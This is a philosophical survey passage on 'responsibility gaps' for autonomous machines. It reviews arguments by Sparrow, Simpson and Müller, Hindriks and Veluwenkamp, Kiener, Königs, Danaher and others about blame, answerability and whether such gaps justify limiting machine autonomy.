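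Child soldiers are different because adults arm them and send them to fight. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They don't think this depends on Kony's criminal aims. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and then stays at home is negligent, even though driving is acceptable and the learner can almost do it. Likewise, the near-autonomy of a weapon does not excuse the people who deploy it.

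This is a strong answer to Sparrow, but it relies on negligence, which means taking an unjustified risk. A machine deployed for a task it is reliable enough to do might still kill the wrong person. Simpson and Müller approach this case through ordinary engineering.

An engineer might design a bridge to withstand temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale and vehicles of up to five tons. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. Setting it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the expected harm from a collapse, and considering who would bear each.

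If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and so probably is the official who inspected it. If the legal standard was too lax and the engineer could not have known this, the public authorities may be responsible. But suppose the bridge falls after rain expected only once in 300 years, and making it strong enough to survive would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller say the deaths may then be no one's fault.

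With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is good enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug. Suppose it ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. We can't tell whether it meets that standard from one patient who hallucinates, only from figures for all the patients. If the drug meets the standard, its maker may still owe the patient compensation, since it knowingly sells something that can do harm. But nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to make the drug safer.

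Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. If armies were permitted to use robots that wrongly attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, no one would be blameworthy for the non-combatants' deaths. They call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". So they deny Sparrow's gap but accept another, which arises even with simple machines that have no ends of their own, such as automatic lifts.

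They must also show that morality sometimes permits such errors in weapons. One might object that an army that sends robots protects its own soldiers by shifting danger onto foreign civilians, who get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller reply that those civilians are already in danger from human soldiers. They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. An army may therefore use the robots only if they put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and only if they are as safe as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller admit that whether any robot will pass this test is a deep and difficult question.

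The test assumes that somebody can estimate how often the machine will fail, which may be impossible if it keeps learning in use. Matthias treats this unpredictability as an excuse for everyone involved. Simpson and Müller's account suggests instead that nobody should use the machine if nobody can tell whether it is safe enough, and that whoever deploys it anyway is probably to blame.

### Blameless, or indirectly someone's fault

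Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, claim more generally that the harm an autonomous machine causes is either blameless or indirectly the fault of a designer, engineer, software developer, manufacturer or regulator, and that there is no gap in either case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, develop the argument and extend it to organisations.

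The critics think that people are too quick to conclude that someone deserves blame when something terrible happens. A person may have had a justification or an excuse. Or she may be exempt from blame altogether, as young children are, because she cannot recognise moral reasons and act on them.

People also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a pedestrian, but he could have avoided the accident earlier, while he was sober. Indirect blame can also fall on someone who did not directly cause the harm. If one man sabotages another's car and it crashes, the saboteur may well be to blame.

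Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish *operators*, who take part directly in what an organisation or machine does, from *enablers*, who design, build, manage or regulate it. They imagine a factory whose safety officers and managers fail to put crucial protections in place. When a machine breaks down and injures a worker, the operators have an excuse, but the safety officers and managers don't. A fully autonomous car has no operator, but if it crashes, the cause may be its engineers' negligence.

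This also helps with the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame. Someone who arranges for a machine to do wrong in order to avoid blame is to blame for doing so.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that comparisons with humans make gaps seem more real than they are. Sparrow compares his weapon with a human pilot, and Himmelreich makes such a comparison part of his definition of a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if the machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison than an adult, and nobody thinks it a problem that young children are blameless. The reply is fair about the machine itself, but when a young child does serious damage, people usually ask whether the adults were at fault.

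Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but people cannot blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, and the two parts of the definition contradict each other.

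This argument works only against gaps defined in this way. Da Silva's definition, for example, isn't contradictory, because it requires only that theories assign less responsibility than seems intuitively appropriate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge other useful conceptions of a gap. So the incoherence argument may change what people should call these cases, but it does not show that they never happen.

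A more important question is whether every harm is either blameless or indirectly someone's fault. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster seems to fall in between, because the small faults of several people may not add up to enough blame for the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a note that one could define a gap as such a shortfall, but their main argument is about cases where no one is to blame.

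Tracing blame back to an earlier choice also depends on how precisely a person must have foreseen the harm, which is disputed. The drunk driver knew before his first drink that drunk drivers cause crashes. On the view that requires more precise foresight, the engineer of a learning machine will often still have an excuse.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the debate about blame distracts from a more practical problem, the control gap. A machine has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. An agent has causal control over whatever it does or causes. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car has a great deal of causal control, since it can kill people, but no moral control. Engineers can still make it behave as if it had some moral control, for instance by programming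 it to slow down near schools.

The amount of control a machine needs depends on the risk it creates. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a careful, sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Her accident may be just as tragic, but unlike the drunk driver, she imposed an acceptable risk on others. In general, an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. A control gap can therefore exist before anyone gets hurt, as it does when the drunk driver gets home safely, but a responsibility gap exists only once there is a harm.

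The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. We might forgive a flaw that is part of the human condition but not a similar flaw in a machine if engineers could have removed it. The critics Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that on this account people may use a machine as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this because the standard for machines may be higher, but they do not say how much higher.

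The enablers have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a *duty of moral control*, a duty to make sure the machine has no control gap. The designers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, and the regulators for whether and where people may use it. Enablers who neglect the duty are directly to blame for the neglect, even if no accident follows. If an accident does follow, they are indirectly to blame for that too.

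There are four ways to close a control gap. Two of them increase control:

- Engineers could turn the machine into a full moral agent, which is not a realistic option for the machines now in use.
- They could design it so that human operators understand it and can intervene effectively. The humans and the machine together would then act as a moral agent would.

The other two reduce the risk, so that the machine needs less control:

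- Safety engineering adds barriers. Some prevent accidents, such as software that caps the financial risk an employee can take. Others limit the damage, such as backup generators.
- Social control changes the circumstances in which the machine works. A regulator might require drones to stay away from built-up areas, for example.

Several of these measures limit autonomy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore provide a reason for limits that does not depend on responsibility gaps. A limit is justified if the machine would be too dangerous without it. They reject Sparrow's ban because they think people can often reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

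Their account is weak in the case that worried Matthias, where a machine is much more dangerous than anyone could have known. They claim that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. But suppose a self-driving car passes every reasonable test and later learns, from unusual traffic in one city, to misjudge cyclists. It now poses an unacceptable risk, although its makers did everything anyone could ask of them.

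Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might answer that we should judge the risk by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, the car had no control gap when it hit the first cyclist. But whichever way we measure the risk, nobody is to blame for the first death.

*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* approaches the subject from the victim's side. It examines how people harmed by machines can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment. Learning that the car met the required standard may not help a cyclist's family much.

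### Everybody answers

Kiener thinks there is usually too much responsibility for the harms of AI, not too little. He means answerability. In his view, causing a harm is enough to make a person answerable for it if she already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. This condition is strict in that she need not be at fault. Williams's blameless lorry driver meets it.

Kiener's argument for strict answerability builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that when someone fails to act on a reason, it persists as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father cannot take his children to the beach today, he should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution, but the death that those precautions were meant to prevent happened anyway. The next best thing he can do is answer to the family, even if they already know all the facts. Kiener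 thinks strict answerability is the best explanation of what the driver owes, but he does not regard the argument as conclusive. Shoemaker and others, who deny that the driver has anything to answer for, can resist it.

Kiener then applies the condition to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up on clear roads, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both were obliged to guard against crashes, so both are answerable.

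Holding other people answerable too does not make either of them less answerable. Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility is not like a pie, where each person's slice gets smaller as more people share it. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may also be answerable.

But people are answerable for a crash only if they actually contributed to it. In another version, Dan's settings make the car accelerate. A fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't, but only Dan is answerable for the crash.

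This abundance creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is not feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people could ease the problem by volunteering to take responsibility. His own account also offers a way out that is not arbitrary. He says that those who bear more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. But it is hard to say who bears more, because Kiener ties this to how much each person contributed, and theories of causation differ on that. On one theory, Carol contributes more if her software would have caused the crash by itself, while on another she contributes more if the crash would not have happened without it.

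Someone might object that the victims still have nobody to blame. Kiener replies that they would not need anyone to blame if they had a fair and workable way of getting answers. Blame could still be appropriate if an inquiry then found somebody at fault. He challenges those who believe in gaps to explain what else blame is for. The challenge is reasonable, but in making it Kiener concedes that culpability may be absent. He has gone from claiming that somebody is responsible to claiming that nobody needs to be culpable.

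### Is responsibility a fact or a practice?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the call to halt AI and the search for ways to bridge the gap, because he thinks technology does not create one. Responsibility takes several forms, such as having to give reasons or being open to blame. Tigard describes it as a dynamic enterprise in which we deal with an immense range of individuals. We don't treat a child, a friend and a stranger the same way when they hurt us. If our practices are already so flexible, they can probably adapt to machines too. A companion paper, *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, considers how people can and cannot hold machines responsible.

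Tigard takes this approach from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that some people are responsible because they have abilities such as free will, and that this makes it right to hold them responsible. On a common reading, they add, Strawson reversed the order, so that our practice of reacting to each other with resentment, gratitude and similar feelings comes first, and being responsible depends on it.

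One worry is that a whole society could get its practice wrong. Oimann and Tollon note that if most people began to blame young children, it would be absurd to conclude that young children had become responsible. Strawson's followers usually reply that a reaction must be fitting, not just common. But then they must say when it is fitting to blame someone for what a machine did. If they say it is fitting only when that person had control and knowledge, they face Matthias's problem again.

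Psychologists have found that people tend to blame robots, which adds a further difficulty. Sparrow can dismiss this as a mistake, since he thinks blaming a robot makes no sense, though Oimann and Tollon would want him to explain why people make that mistake. The finding is most awkward for someone like Tigard, who thinks our reactions help determine who is responsible. He may have to take seriously the idea that robots deserve blame.

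Oimann and Tollon call the debate about machines "old wine in new bottles". They examine seven authors and find that Sparrow and Himmelreich both treat responsibility as a fact that depends on abilities such as control, and disagree only about whether a commander has enough control. Tigard treats responsibility as a practice, so he and Sparrow are mostly arguing about different things. Oimann and Tollon found no author who treats responsibility as a practice and also believes in gaps. They think this explains why the debate has made so little progress. They also complain that philosophers discuss weapons and self-driving cars in general terms and seldom look at what particular systems can do.

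Their diagnosis fits Tigard's dispute with Sparrow well, but not every dispute about gaps. For example, two people could agree completely about what responsibility is and still disagree about whether an army may use a robot that sometimes attacks civilians by mistake, because that is mainly a question about risk.

Veluwenkamp argues that philosophers have defined "responsibility gap" in so many ways that the concept is defective, and he proposes two replacements. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame (Königs also treats the problem as one of knowledge). A *control misalignment* exists when the wrong people or systems have control.

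Both new concepts should be useful in practice, because an investigator can look for evidence and an organisation can redistribute control. But they don't cover every case the old concept was meant to cover. Even if everyone knew all the facts and control were where it should be, a machine could still cause a harm for which no one is to blame.

### Harms without fault

In Version A of the hospital case, the purchasing agent orders alone. On Himmelreich's account, the hospital controlled whether patients faced the risk of an unsuitable substitute, even though it did not control which product the agent chose. Simpson and Müller would ask how often the agent may order an unsuitable drug and whether anyone had checked that it met this standard. One injury cannot show whether it did. If nobody had checked, they would probably blame the hospital or the software company. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp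 would ask whether someone should have made the agent compare preservatives, as a trained human buyer probably would have done. If so, there was a control gap, and those who neglected to close it are indirectly to blame. If not, the injury was an accident. Kiener would say that in either case the company's engineers, the managers who deployed the agent, and perhaps the ward staff owe the patient an answer. Tigard would add that the patient can hold people responsible in ways other than blaming them.

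The critics make gaps look much rarer than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. Much of what looks like missing culpability is really negligence by people who were far away when the harm happened. If Kiener is right about the lorry driver, there is also seldom a gap in answerability for harms to victims like the cyclist or the patient.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both those who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem and those who reduce it to a single dimension. The critics' arguments do less to remove the other gaps they describe. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, for instance, discuss blame. Even if they are right, a government office may still be unable to explain why its software refused someone a benefit.

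None of the critics blames anyone for a harm when everyone took proper care. Simpson and Müller say openly that no one is to blame, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp call such harms blameless. Many ordinary accidents are blameless too, but machines can increase the number of blameless harms. Suppose a careless pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He is to blame for their deaths. If an army replaces him with a drone that makes the same mistake, and its designers and commander all took proper care, no one is to blame. Replacing people with machines can therefore turn culpable killings into blameless ones, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that the comparison with a human does not show that the drone deserves blame.

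A culpability gap therefore remains for harms without fault, and perhaps also for harms to which many people each contributed a little fault. Some of the faultless harms fit Matthias's description because nobody could have foreseen the danger, as with the car that learned to misjudge cyclists. In other cases, the deployer knows roughly how often the machine will fail and is blameless only because using it is still justified. The number of these cases depends on how reliable machines morally have to be. Simpson and Müller note that if machines had to be perfectly reliable, someone would be to blame for every failure unless they had an excuse.

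## Would a gap be a good enough reason to limit autonomy?

Even if learning machines do sometimes cause harms for which no one is culpable, that alone does not justify limiting their autonomy. The gap must also be bad enough to outweigh what people lose by restricting a useful machine. Philosophers who worry about gaps usually fear that people will take less care if nobody can blame them, or that having no one responsible for a death disrespects the victim. John Danaher adds that the public may want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, but he and others also argue that a gap can sometimes be good.

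### Incentives to take care

People who expect blame for an accident have a reason to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that designers, regulators and operators will lose this reason if they can legitimately escape blame, and Sparrow has the same worry about war crimes.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that this misunderstands when gaps arise. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once it sets off, she can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to look for risks beforehand, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Its autonomy does not excuse her, because she should have looked. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt people. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

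If so, careless and malicious people have as much to fear as before. Others may justly blame the engineer, demand compensation from her and punish her. Königs adds that even if the vehicle's autonomy somehow made her blameless, it might still be fair to make her pay compensation.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs does not take autonomy seriously enough. If a robot is autonomous in the strict sense, which Champagne compares to free will, its makers cannot foresee and limit what it does. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. But this hardly excuses the makers, because releasing a machine looks reckless if nobody can limit what it may do to people. Champagne himself says people could simply not release it, and that nobody has built such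 a robot yet.

Königs's reply is persuasive about carelessness, but a gap still removes the incentive to do *more* than due care requires. Once a carmaker has run every test a reasonable engineer would run, fear of blame gives it no reason to invent a better test or sell fewer cars. Königs also concedes that it is hard to say what due care requires when a technology is new, and he expects some people to get more blame than they deserve and others less. Clearer safety standards would help, as would a law that made companies pay for every injury, and neither requires limiting what the machine may do.

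### Respect for the victims

Sparrow's main objection is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for it disrespects them. This objection would stand even if everyone took perfect care. Königs first asks whether a gap breaks any of the accepted rules for fighting justly. These require soldiers to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means that will work. An army can follow all three rules while using a weapon whose actions no one is responsible for. If the weapon bombs a village, the army has broken the rules even if someone is responsible. Sparrow therefore needs a separate rule that someone must be responsible for the deaths, which he bases on respect.

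Königs doubts that respect can support such a rule. He suggests that an army could show respect in other ways, such as putting up monuments to the people its weapons killed or holding a minute's silence. The best way to respect civilians may be to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. He also points out that these weapons express disrespect partly by convention, as Sparrow admits. Königs thinks people should change or ignore a convention if it stands in the way of saving lives.

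The monuments are the weakest part of this reply. Sparrow holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and they can't learn that from a monument. An insult can also be harmful even if it depends on convention. How people treat the dead is largely conventional, yet an army that left enemy bodies to rot would wrong the families. Königs has a stronger argument when he says that showing respect matters less than saving even a single life.

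In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny that using autonomous weapons shows less respect than using the weapons armies already accept. They suggest that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect.

Sparrow could answer that a soldier at least decides to kill a particular person, whereas nobody makes that decision when a robot picks the target. This difference may well matter for machines meant to kill people. It matters much less for cars and hospital software, which harm people only by accident, because a human driver who accidentally hits a cyclist didn't decide to kill her either.

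### A wish for punishment

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) raises a different worry, based on psychology. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when this leaves the punishers worse off. Many say they favour deterrence, but in practice they tend to match punishment to what the offender deserves. In July 2015 the *Financial Times* reported that a robot had killed a worker at a German car plant, and some people called the death the first robot homicide.

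Danaher thinks such cases will often leave nobody to punish. The robot lacks the mental capacities that would make punishment appropriate. On the account Danaher adopts, its makers deserve retributive blame only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. He therefore finds more gaps than Königs, for whom any negligence is enough. If many programmers built the robot, each may deserve only a small part of the blame. Danaher says there is a *retribution gap* when people want retribution but nobody deserves it.

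Someone who believes in retribution might see no problem with a gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he expects bad side effects. People may scapegoat programmers who did nothing wrong. Manufacturers may exploit how the public assigns blame. In one study, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more independently, so a company at fault might design its robots to draw blame away from itself. And if courts keep finding nobody to punish, citizens may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves.

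One remedy would be to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops' crimes. Danaher warns that this can be unjust. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher says he does not object to autonomous robots, and he also fears that too strict a standard could delay or block self-driving cars that would reduce road deaths.

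The retribution gap is a weak reason to limit autonomy. Königs finds it odd to wish for more blameworthy people just so that everyone's desire to blame is satisfied. A limit might also satisfy that desire unfairly. If the hospital had a pharmacist approve the purchasing agent's orders, the public would have someone to punish after an injury, whether or not she deserved it.

The loss of trust in the law is a more serious concern, but how serious is uncertain. The legal theorists Danaher relies on think people's intuitions about punishment are fairly fixed, while their critics think these intuitions vary with culture and can change. If the critics are right, people might learn to accept that some deaths have no culprit, especially if an inquiry explained what had happened. Danaher sees an opportunity here for opponents of retribution, who could argue for punishments designed to reduce harm.

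### Is a gap bad by definition?

Champagne thinks nobody should have to explain why responsibility gaps are bad, because the term, like "calamity", already means something bad. A hurricane can pass far out at sea without troubling anyone, but a calamity that troubles no one is a contradiction. He argues that responsibility is good and "gap" signals its absence, so Königs cannot accept that gaps exist and deny that they are a problem.

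Königs anticipated this. If gaps are bad by definition, he writes, his claim is simply that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it does little to help the argument for limits. Someone who defines gaps as bad must show that the missing responsibility is bad to prove that any gaps exist, so the same dispute arises again over the first premise.

We also cannot tell from the definition how bad a gap is. Champagne says that the responsibility gap is at least a problem in the way that the mind-body problem is, but the mind-body problem has not led anyone to restrict anything. Even if a gap is a real calamity, it may be better than limiting autonomy.

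Champagne also compares autonomous AI to a gun in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. A detective's revolver holds six cartoon cowboys instead of bullets. When they fly off in a direction of their own choosing, he throws the gun away. Champagne suggests that people might do the same with autonomous AI, since clever machines without autonomy will meet most needs. But a gun whose bullets choose their own direction is unsafe no matter who is responsible for it, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp already accept limits on machines that are too dangerous. If the cowboys hit innocent people less often than ordinary bullets do, the detective would have a good reason to keep the revolver.

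### Can a gap be a good thing?

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a gap, because responsibility for tragic choices can be an unfair burden. In a tragic choice, a person cannot fulfil one moral duty without failing in another. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 50 and 80, but only enough time and equipment to save one.

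Danaher follows Bernard Williams in holding that the doctor's duty to the other patient remains even after she has chosen well, though some philosophers would disagree. Moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. A man who thinks his wedding was on a Friday stops believing it when he looks up the date and finds that it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, he may go on regretting that he missed New York. Similarly, the doctor may always feel that she failed the patient who died.

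People can cope with tragic choices by pretending that the choices are not tragic, by making them and living with the guilt, or by handing them to someone else. Handing them to someone else moves the burden to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users do not have to, and some find the work very distressing. Today's machines feel no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating a tragic choice to one could spare everybody the burden. This works only if people do not then insist on finding a human to hold responsible.

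His conditions are that the machine is reliable and weighs the conflicting duties, that people discuss openly beforehand whether the choice really is tragic, and that they keep making enough hard choices themselves to stay able to do so. If the machine causes serious and unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people keep their responsibility when they delegate. On his view, managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers may be right to ask him even if he divides it badly, and they ask him precisely so that they don't have to decide themselves. Danaher adds that people should not have been held responsible for tragic choices in the first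 place.

The last point weakens Danaher's case for machines. If the doctor deserves no blame, people can stop blaming her without replacing her. A machine would then help only with the guilt she feels anyway. It might also make things worse for the dead patient's family. Danaher thinks it is sometimes better if a system does not reveal how it weighed competing duties, but then nobody could tell the family why the machine saved the other patient.

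His argument also does not cover most accidents. The hospital's purchasing agent faced no tragic choice when it bought a drug with an unsuitable preservative, because buying a safer product would have wronged nobody. Deciding which of two patients got the last dose would have been a tragic choice.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, see some value in responsibility gaps even when nothing about the choice is tragic. Suppose a government has to decide whether officials or software will handle applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, including denying some people money they are owed. If officials handled the applications, somebody would be responsible for the mistakes. This seems a natural reason to prefer the officials, but Mainz and colleagues think it is also a reason to prefer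 the software, since being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

Being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person partly because it leads to guilt, blame and punishment. But Mainz and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Victor Tadros, think it makes a person's life worse even if nobody ever finds out. Suppose a parent learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and their injuries are the same. The parent would surely hope that Anna was not the attacker. She would still hope this if both had died and nobody else would ever know.

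Mainz and colleagues argue that avoiding wrongdoing matters more than earning credit. This is their reply to the objection that the software also deprives officials of credit for good decisions. Suppose someone who screens job applications gains 10 points for each correct decision and loses 10 for each wrong one. They would score 20 for two correct decisions, and also for three correct decisions and one rejection out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather have made just the two correct decisions.

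Mainz and colleagues claim only that this is one reason in favour of gaps, and they allow that people should perhaps avoid most real gaps, all things considered. An applicant who has lost her rent money may care little about the moral record of the official who refused her. But they correct an assumption behind the second premise. Even if a death with no one responsible is worse in one way than a death for which someone is to blame, it is better in another, because it makes no one a wrongdoer.

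### Accidents that are nobody's fault

People already accept many products that cause harm that is no one's fault. A tyre can burst on a well-maintained car, and a properly tested medicine can cause a rare reaction. Responsibility gaps may also occur without AI. Da Silva mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the plane crash on Mount Erebus, where the people involved were responsible, but perhaps not responsible enough to account for all the harm. Few people think this is a reason to ban oil tankers and airliners.

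Sparrow can accept such accidents, including a rifle's occasional misfire, because he objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

In *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, Rao (2023) argues that most autonomous weapons pass this test. The paper is a student essay that received an honourable mention in an Oxford ethics competition. Rao considers weapons that can find and attack targets without human approval but have no mental states and perform a fairly specific task, such as patrolling an area and killing enemy combatants when the law allows it. If such a weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, somebody may have programmed it to do so or used it knowing that it probably would. Otherwise, the cause is often gross negligence.

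To be responsible, the developers need not have foreseen exactly how the weapon would fail. Engineers know that image-recognition software sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers. If they have not ruled this out with enough confidence and the weapon then kills a civilian, Rao holds them responsible, just as a manufacturer would be responsible if its untested missile hit a hospital because of a faulty targeting system. That leaves a small number of freak accidents, which Rao compares to a gun misfiring. The important question is then how often the weapon kills the wrong people. Rao admits that sufficiently careful checks may not be possible yet, and thinks this might justify a delay but not a ban.

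Rao offers no figures, and people could disagree about how much confidence is enough. But the essay reveals a problem with the word "typically". Suppose careless design causes 90 of a weapon's 100 wrongful killings, and nobody is responsible for the other 10. If engineers then eliminate all the careless errors, the weapon wrongfully kills only 10 people, but nobody is responsible for any of those deaths. If "typically" refers to the proportion of wrongful deaths for which someone is responsible, eliminating the errors has made an acceptable weapon unacceptable.

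Medicines show the same pattern. As manufacturers and regulators do their work better, a larger proportion of the remaining injuries are nobody's fault. Sparrow could instead count the deaths for which nobody is responsible, but then he would have to say how many are too many and compare them with the deaths the alternative would cause.

### Ten deaths or thirty

Suppose that an autonomous transport system causes 10 deaths a year, and that nobody is culpable for 4 of them. If people ran the system instead, they would cause 30 deaths, and someone would be culpable for each. (This favours limits, because in reality some of the deaths that people cause are blameless too.)

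| | Autonomous system | Human-run system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with someone culpable | 6 | 30 |
| Deaths with no one culpable | 4 | 0 |
| All deaths | 10 | 30 |

Most deaths from the autonomous system have a culprit, so it seems to pass Sparrow's test. Someone who still prefers the human-run system must think that a death without a culprit is much worse than a death with one. Let a death with a culprit count as 1 and a death without one as *w*. The autonomous system then scores 6 + 4*w* and the human-run system scores 30. On this weighting, the human-run system is better only if *w* is greater than 6, meaning that one death without a culprit is worse than six deaths with one.

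If Mainz and colleagues are right, even that is not enough. Suppose that being culpable for a death is bad for the culprit, and that this makes the death a tenth worse overall. A death with a culprit then counts as 1.1, and *w* must be greater than 6.6.

Respect for victims hardly seems to justify such a figure. Suppose that a million people share the risk equally. Under the autonomous system, each has a 10 in a million chance of dying in a given year. Switching to the human-run system would remove a 4 in a million chance of dying with nobody to blame, but it would triple the overall chance of dying to 30 in a million. Few people would feel respected by this exchange. The 20 additional deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say in advance who will die, but the victims' families would surely rather have them alive than have someone to blame.

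The calculation changes if the risk is not shared equally. If the 10 victims were all pedestrians who would have been safe under the human-run system, they could complain that others had gained safety at their expense. But they could make the same complaint if someone were culpable for every death.

A defender of limits might deny that the number of deaths settles the question. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Perhaps it is also wrong to use a machine that kills people when no one is responsible for their deaths, however many lives it saves. Sparrow's condition for a just war is a rule of this kind.

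The surgeon, however, is plainly culpable for wronging the patient, whereas everybody took proper care in the case of the 4 deaths. If deploying the system is itself the wrong, then whoever deployed it is to blame for that, and the victims' families have someone to hold responsible after all. Sparrow could answer that the deployer is to blame for showing disrespect but not for the deaths. This is consistent, but it assumes that carefully choosing the system that kills the fewest people shows disrespect, which may be plausible for a weapon that hunts people but not for a bus.

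The families may also lose less than the word "gap" suggests. If Kiener is right that people can be answerable without being at fault, the deployer still owes the 4 families an explanation, and they lack only someone who deserves blame.

A gap could still be a good enough reason to choose the human-run system if the two systems were almost equally safe. If the human-run system caused 10 deaths instead of 30, it would be better if *w* were even slightly greater than 1. If it caused 12, *w* would have to be greater than 1.5. Königs would probably choose the autonomous system even if the human-run system caused only 11, since he thinks one life outweighs a show of respect, but others could reasonably disagree.

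There are also alternatives to handing the whole job back to people. Suppose a limit on the autonomous system raised the number of deaths it caused from 10 to 12 and ensured that someone was culpable for each. The limit would then be justified if *w* were greater than 1.5, which is a far less demanding claim than that one death is worse than six. But this assumes the limit would make a human culpable for every death.

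## Which limits on autonomy could restore a responsible human?

A limit on autonomy makes someone culpable for a harm only if it gives them enough control over the machine and enough knowledge of what may happen. Many limits provide only one of these. Whether a limit works also depends on why nobody was responsible before, which arguments for limits often leave unclear.

### Which kind of autonomy causes the gap?

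Matthias traces the responsibility gap to learning, because nobody can predict what a machine will do after it has changed itself. Sparrow traces it to weapons that choose their targets for reasons of their own. A common remedy is to stop the machine from acting without a human's approval, but this doesn't change what it learns or how it chooses. People who propose this remedy are therefore using "autonomy" in a different sense from the one that describes the problem.

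Suppose the lift in Matthias's office tower example can move only when an attendant presses a button. The lift still learns from the building's traffic, and the attendant knows no better than the manufacturer why it is about to go to the basement. If he presses the button and an executive misses a meeting, he could have prevented this but had no reason to.

Nobody could predict the lift's next move, but requiring approval lets the attendant see each move before it happens. He still doesn't know what will come of it. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacist knows that the agent is about to order a certain product but may not know that its preservative can harm patients with kidney disease. So the argument for limits also needs the claim that whoever approves an action can judge its likely results.

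Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to describe how much control blame requires. A person's action must come from a process of her own that responds to reasons, and the outcome must depend in the right way on what she does, but she need not have been able to do otherwise. She controls a particular consequence only if we can also reasonably expect her to believe that it will or may follow, and we cannot reasonably expect that of the lift attendant.

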